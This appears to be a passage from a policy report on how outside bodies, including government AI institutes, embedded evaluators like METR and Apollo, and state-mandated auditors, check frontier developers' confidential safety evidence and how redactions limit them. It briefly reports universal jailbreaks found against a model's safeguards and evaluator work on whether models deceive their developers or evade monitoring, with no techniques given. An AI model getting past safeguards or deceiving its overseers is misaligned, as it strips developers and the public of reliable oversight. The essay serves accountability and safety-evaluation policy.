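Several bodies can, or soon will be able to, examine evidence that the public can't see. They differ greatly in what they can demand and what they can say afterwards.

| Checker | Power over the developer | Access | Independence | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Can't block a release | Early access, by agreement | Part of the British government | Its own findings, some of which appear in developers' documents |
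| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Can't block a release, but its parent department can restrict exports | By agreement | Part of the US Commerce Department | Its own assessments, such as the joint one of Kimi K3 |
| EU AI Office and experts it appoints | Can demand access, require changes and impose fines | Can include source code | Public body with independent experts | Conclusions, within EU confidentiality rules |
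| METR at Anthropic | Can only report | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Takes no payment | Findings without Anthropic's approval, minus redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Can only report | Limited, for one chapter of a risk report | Non-profit that also tests models for developers | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Can only report | Set separately for each | Varies | Varies, with redactions |
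| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | State law requires the audit | State law sets the terms | Outside firm that the developer hires | State law sets the terms |

The British and American institutes have the expertise to judge whether a test was hard enough, but developers don't have to let them finish or follow their advice. Transformer made this complaint about GPT-5.5, and the release of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly supported it, since official clearance evidently didn't mean that the safeguards had withstood attack. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners until the White House cleared a wider release on 8 July 2026. *Policy Pulse* reported that the system card published with the public launch disclosed that the British institute had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks, often within hours, and that some of them let the model carry out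 long tasks by itself.

The public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic. A company naturally quotes the most flattering sentence, so such a verdict deserves more weight when the institute publishes it itself and states how many hours its testers spent and what access they had.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act it can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's confidentiality rules would let the Office test a weapons safeguard without revealing the jailbreak technique, but it would still need people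 skilled in both jailbreaking and biology, who are scarce.

Government checkers have their own interests. Britain, which runs one of the institutes, is counting on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of its AI Biosecurity Lab's funding, and an American agency answers to an administration that wants American companies to lead. Neither fact shows that a finding is wrong, but agreement between institutes in different countries would be more reassuring than a finding from either one alone.

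### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows that evidence to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions.

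Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover.

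SecureBio has much weaker terms, although its work is the most relevant to weapons refusals. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Redactions could remove a pathogen's name or a laboratory step, just as they remove trade secrets from METR's reports, even though biology contains more information that nobody should publish. Because Anthropic must approve the whole review, it could also withhold an unfavourable verdict that contains no hazardous detail.

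OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Their announced work mostly concerns whether models might deceive or work against the company, and whether its monitoring would detect this. None of it directly tests whether a member of the public could get weapons help from ChatGPT.

The terms also give assessors less access than an employee would have. Apollo's staff may not have substantive conversations with OpenAI employees outside a pre-approved list unless they involve the company, and no assessor can read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards yet exist. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects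 that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the objection.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right that makes the restrictions more tolerable: Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but insists that it doesn't meet Sam Altman's September pledge, which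 seems a fair reading of both the arrangement and the pledge.

Evaluators also differ in how much they depend on the companies, and one that needs next year's contract may soften a report without being asked. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this sort.

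### What a redacted report can still prove

METR has published conclusions before when a company held back evidence. In autumn 2026, in work separate from the embedded programme, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

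Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is close to the argument for withholding a jailbreak, but outsiders have more reason to ask whether safety is the real motive, because a company gains commercially from hiding how it trains models and not from hiding a pathogen's name.

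Smaller redactions do much less damage. When METR (2025) reviewed the testing of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR did so, disclosed the change and kept its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also read the complete version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions.

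A statement of this kind would work well for weapons safeguards. An evaluator could write that it had read all the transcripts, that the company had removed only hazardous biological information, and that nothing removed would change the verdict. This would tell readers how much the missing material matters to the safeguard claim without helping attackers, although readers would still have to trust the evaluator.

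### Audits and redactions in state law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

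These auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify this. The audits should help establish whether promised tests took place and were described honestly, but may do little to show whether the tests were rigorous enough. If a framework promises 40 hours of red teaming on biological weapons and the developer does them, an auditor could report full compliance even if any competent tester would have asked for 400. A developer could also make its framework vaguer, so that it contains fewer commitments an auditor could find unmet.

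The full audit evidence will probably stay private, so the redaction rules matter. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years.

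The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had its own list of permitted redactions, including any needed to protect public safety from risks the developer could reasonably predict. The legislature has since amended the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended Act as sharing a core template with the California and Illinois laws, so New York's redaction rule is probably close to California's now.

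Public safety is a good reason to redact private test questions, jailbreak prompts and a model's answers, but a poor reason to redact how many hours testers spent, what qualifications they had or which safeguards were switched on. A developer might try to withhold those details as trade secrets instead. The duty to explain each redaction is useful partly because the developer would have to say so.

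### Whether claims of safety deserve more openness

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the evidence consists mostly of the model's failures, and a failed attempt to explain a procedure is little use to anyone. Outsiders also need evidence more for this kind of claim than for a warning that a model is dangerous, because people relax when they hear that a product is safe, whereas a warning makes them more careful even if they can't check it.

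The argument fits claims about ability better than claims about safeguards. If a developer is right that a model can't help with a weapon, a jailbreak should release nothing useful, but a capable model with safeguards could still help anyone who bypassed them. Publishing 300 failed attacks would show attackers which approaches to skip and perhaps which ones nearly worked. OpenAI could have supported its statement about GPT-5.5 by publishing the jailbreaks that the launch version blocked, but if the repair had been incomplete, this would have given attackers promising prompts. Letting the British institute rerun the jailbreaks would have given the public better evidence at almost no risk.

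Publishing the full evidence even for a claim about a model's ability can become dangerous if the claim later proves false. Suppose a developer announces that its model answered only 12 of 200 virology questions correctly, and publishes all the questions along with the model's wrong answers. Eight months later, another team gives the same model a literature search tool, and it answers 130 correctly. The old answers are still useless, but the questions now show a novice what to ask, and the developer can't take them back. This could happen even if the original test was sound, because the next model may be better.

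If the developer had instead published its method, along with the score, the hours and the fact that the model had no search tool, other researchers could have spotted the weakness on the first day. Publishing how a company tested its model helps people discover that a safety claim is wrong, and does no harm if it is. Releasing the test material as well is safe only as long as the claim remains true, and that is still in doubt.

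Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a real example, though it concerns the speed of AI research. The public version said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

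The public sentence wasn't clearly false, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. Nobody without the private version could have known this. One more sentence would have disclosed both without giving competitors any technical detail. A company would be making the same kind of omission about a weapons safeguard if it reported "no universal jailbreak found" and left out that one tester got answers to nine questions out of ten.

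A claim that a safeguard has failed can also do damage when its evidence is secret. Customers lost access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's later tests, gave attackers almost no extra help. Testers who make such a claim may therefore have a duty to prove it to someone before a government acts on it. They can prove it to an institute with the right expertise, since a private demonstration is enough to justify or prevent a shutdown.

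California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose safeguards fail soon after it vouched for them could rely on that exception if it had tested them seriously. To check this, the state's attorney general would need to compare what the developer published with what it knew at the time. Much of that information may be in the redacted passages, which the law requires the developer to keep for five years.
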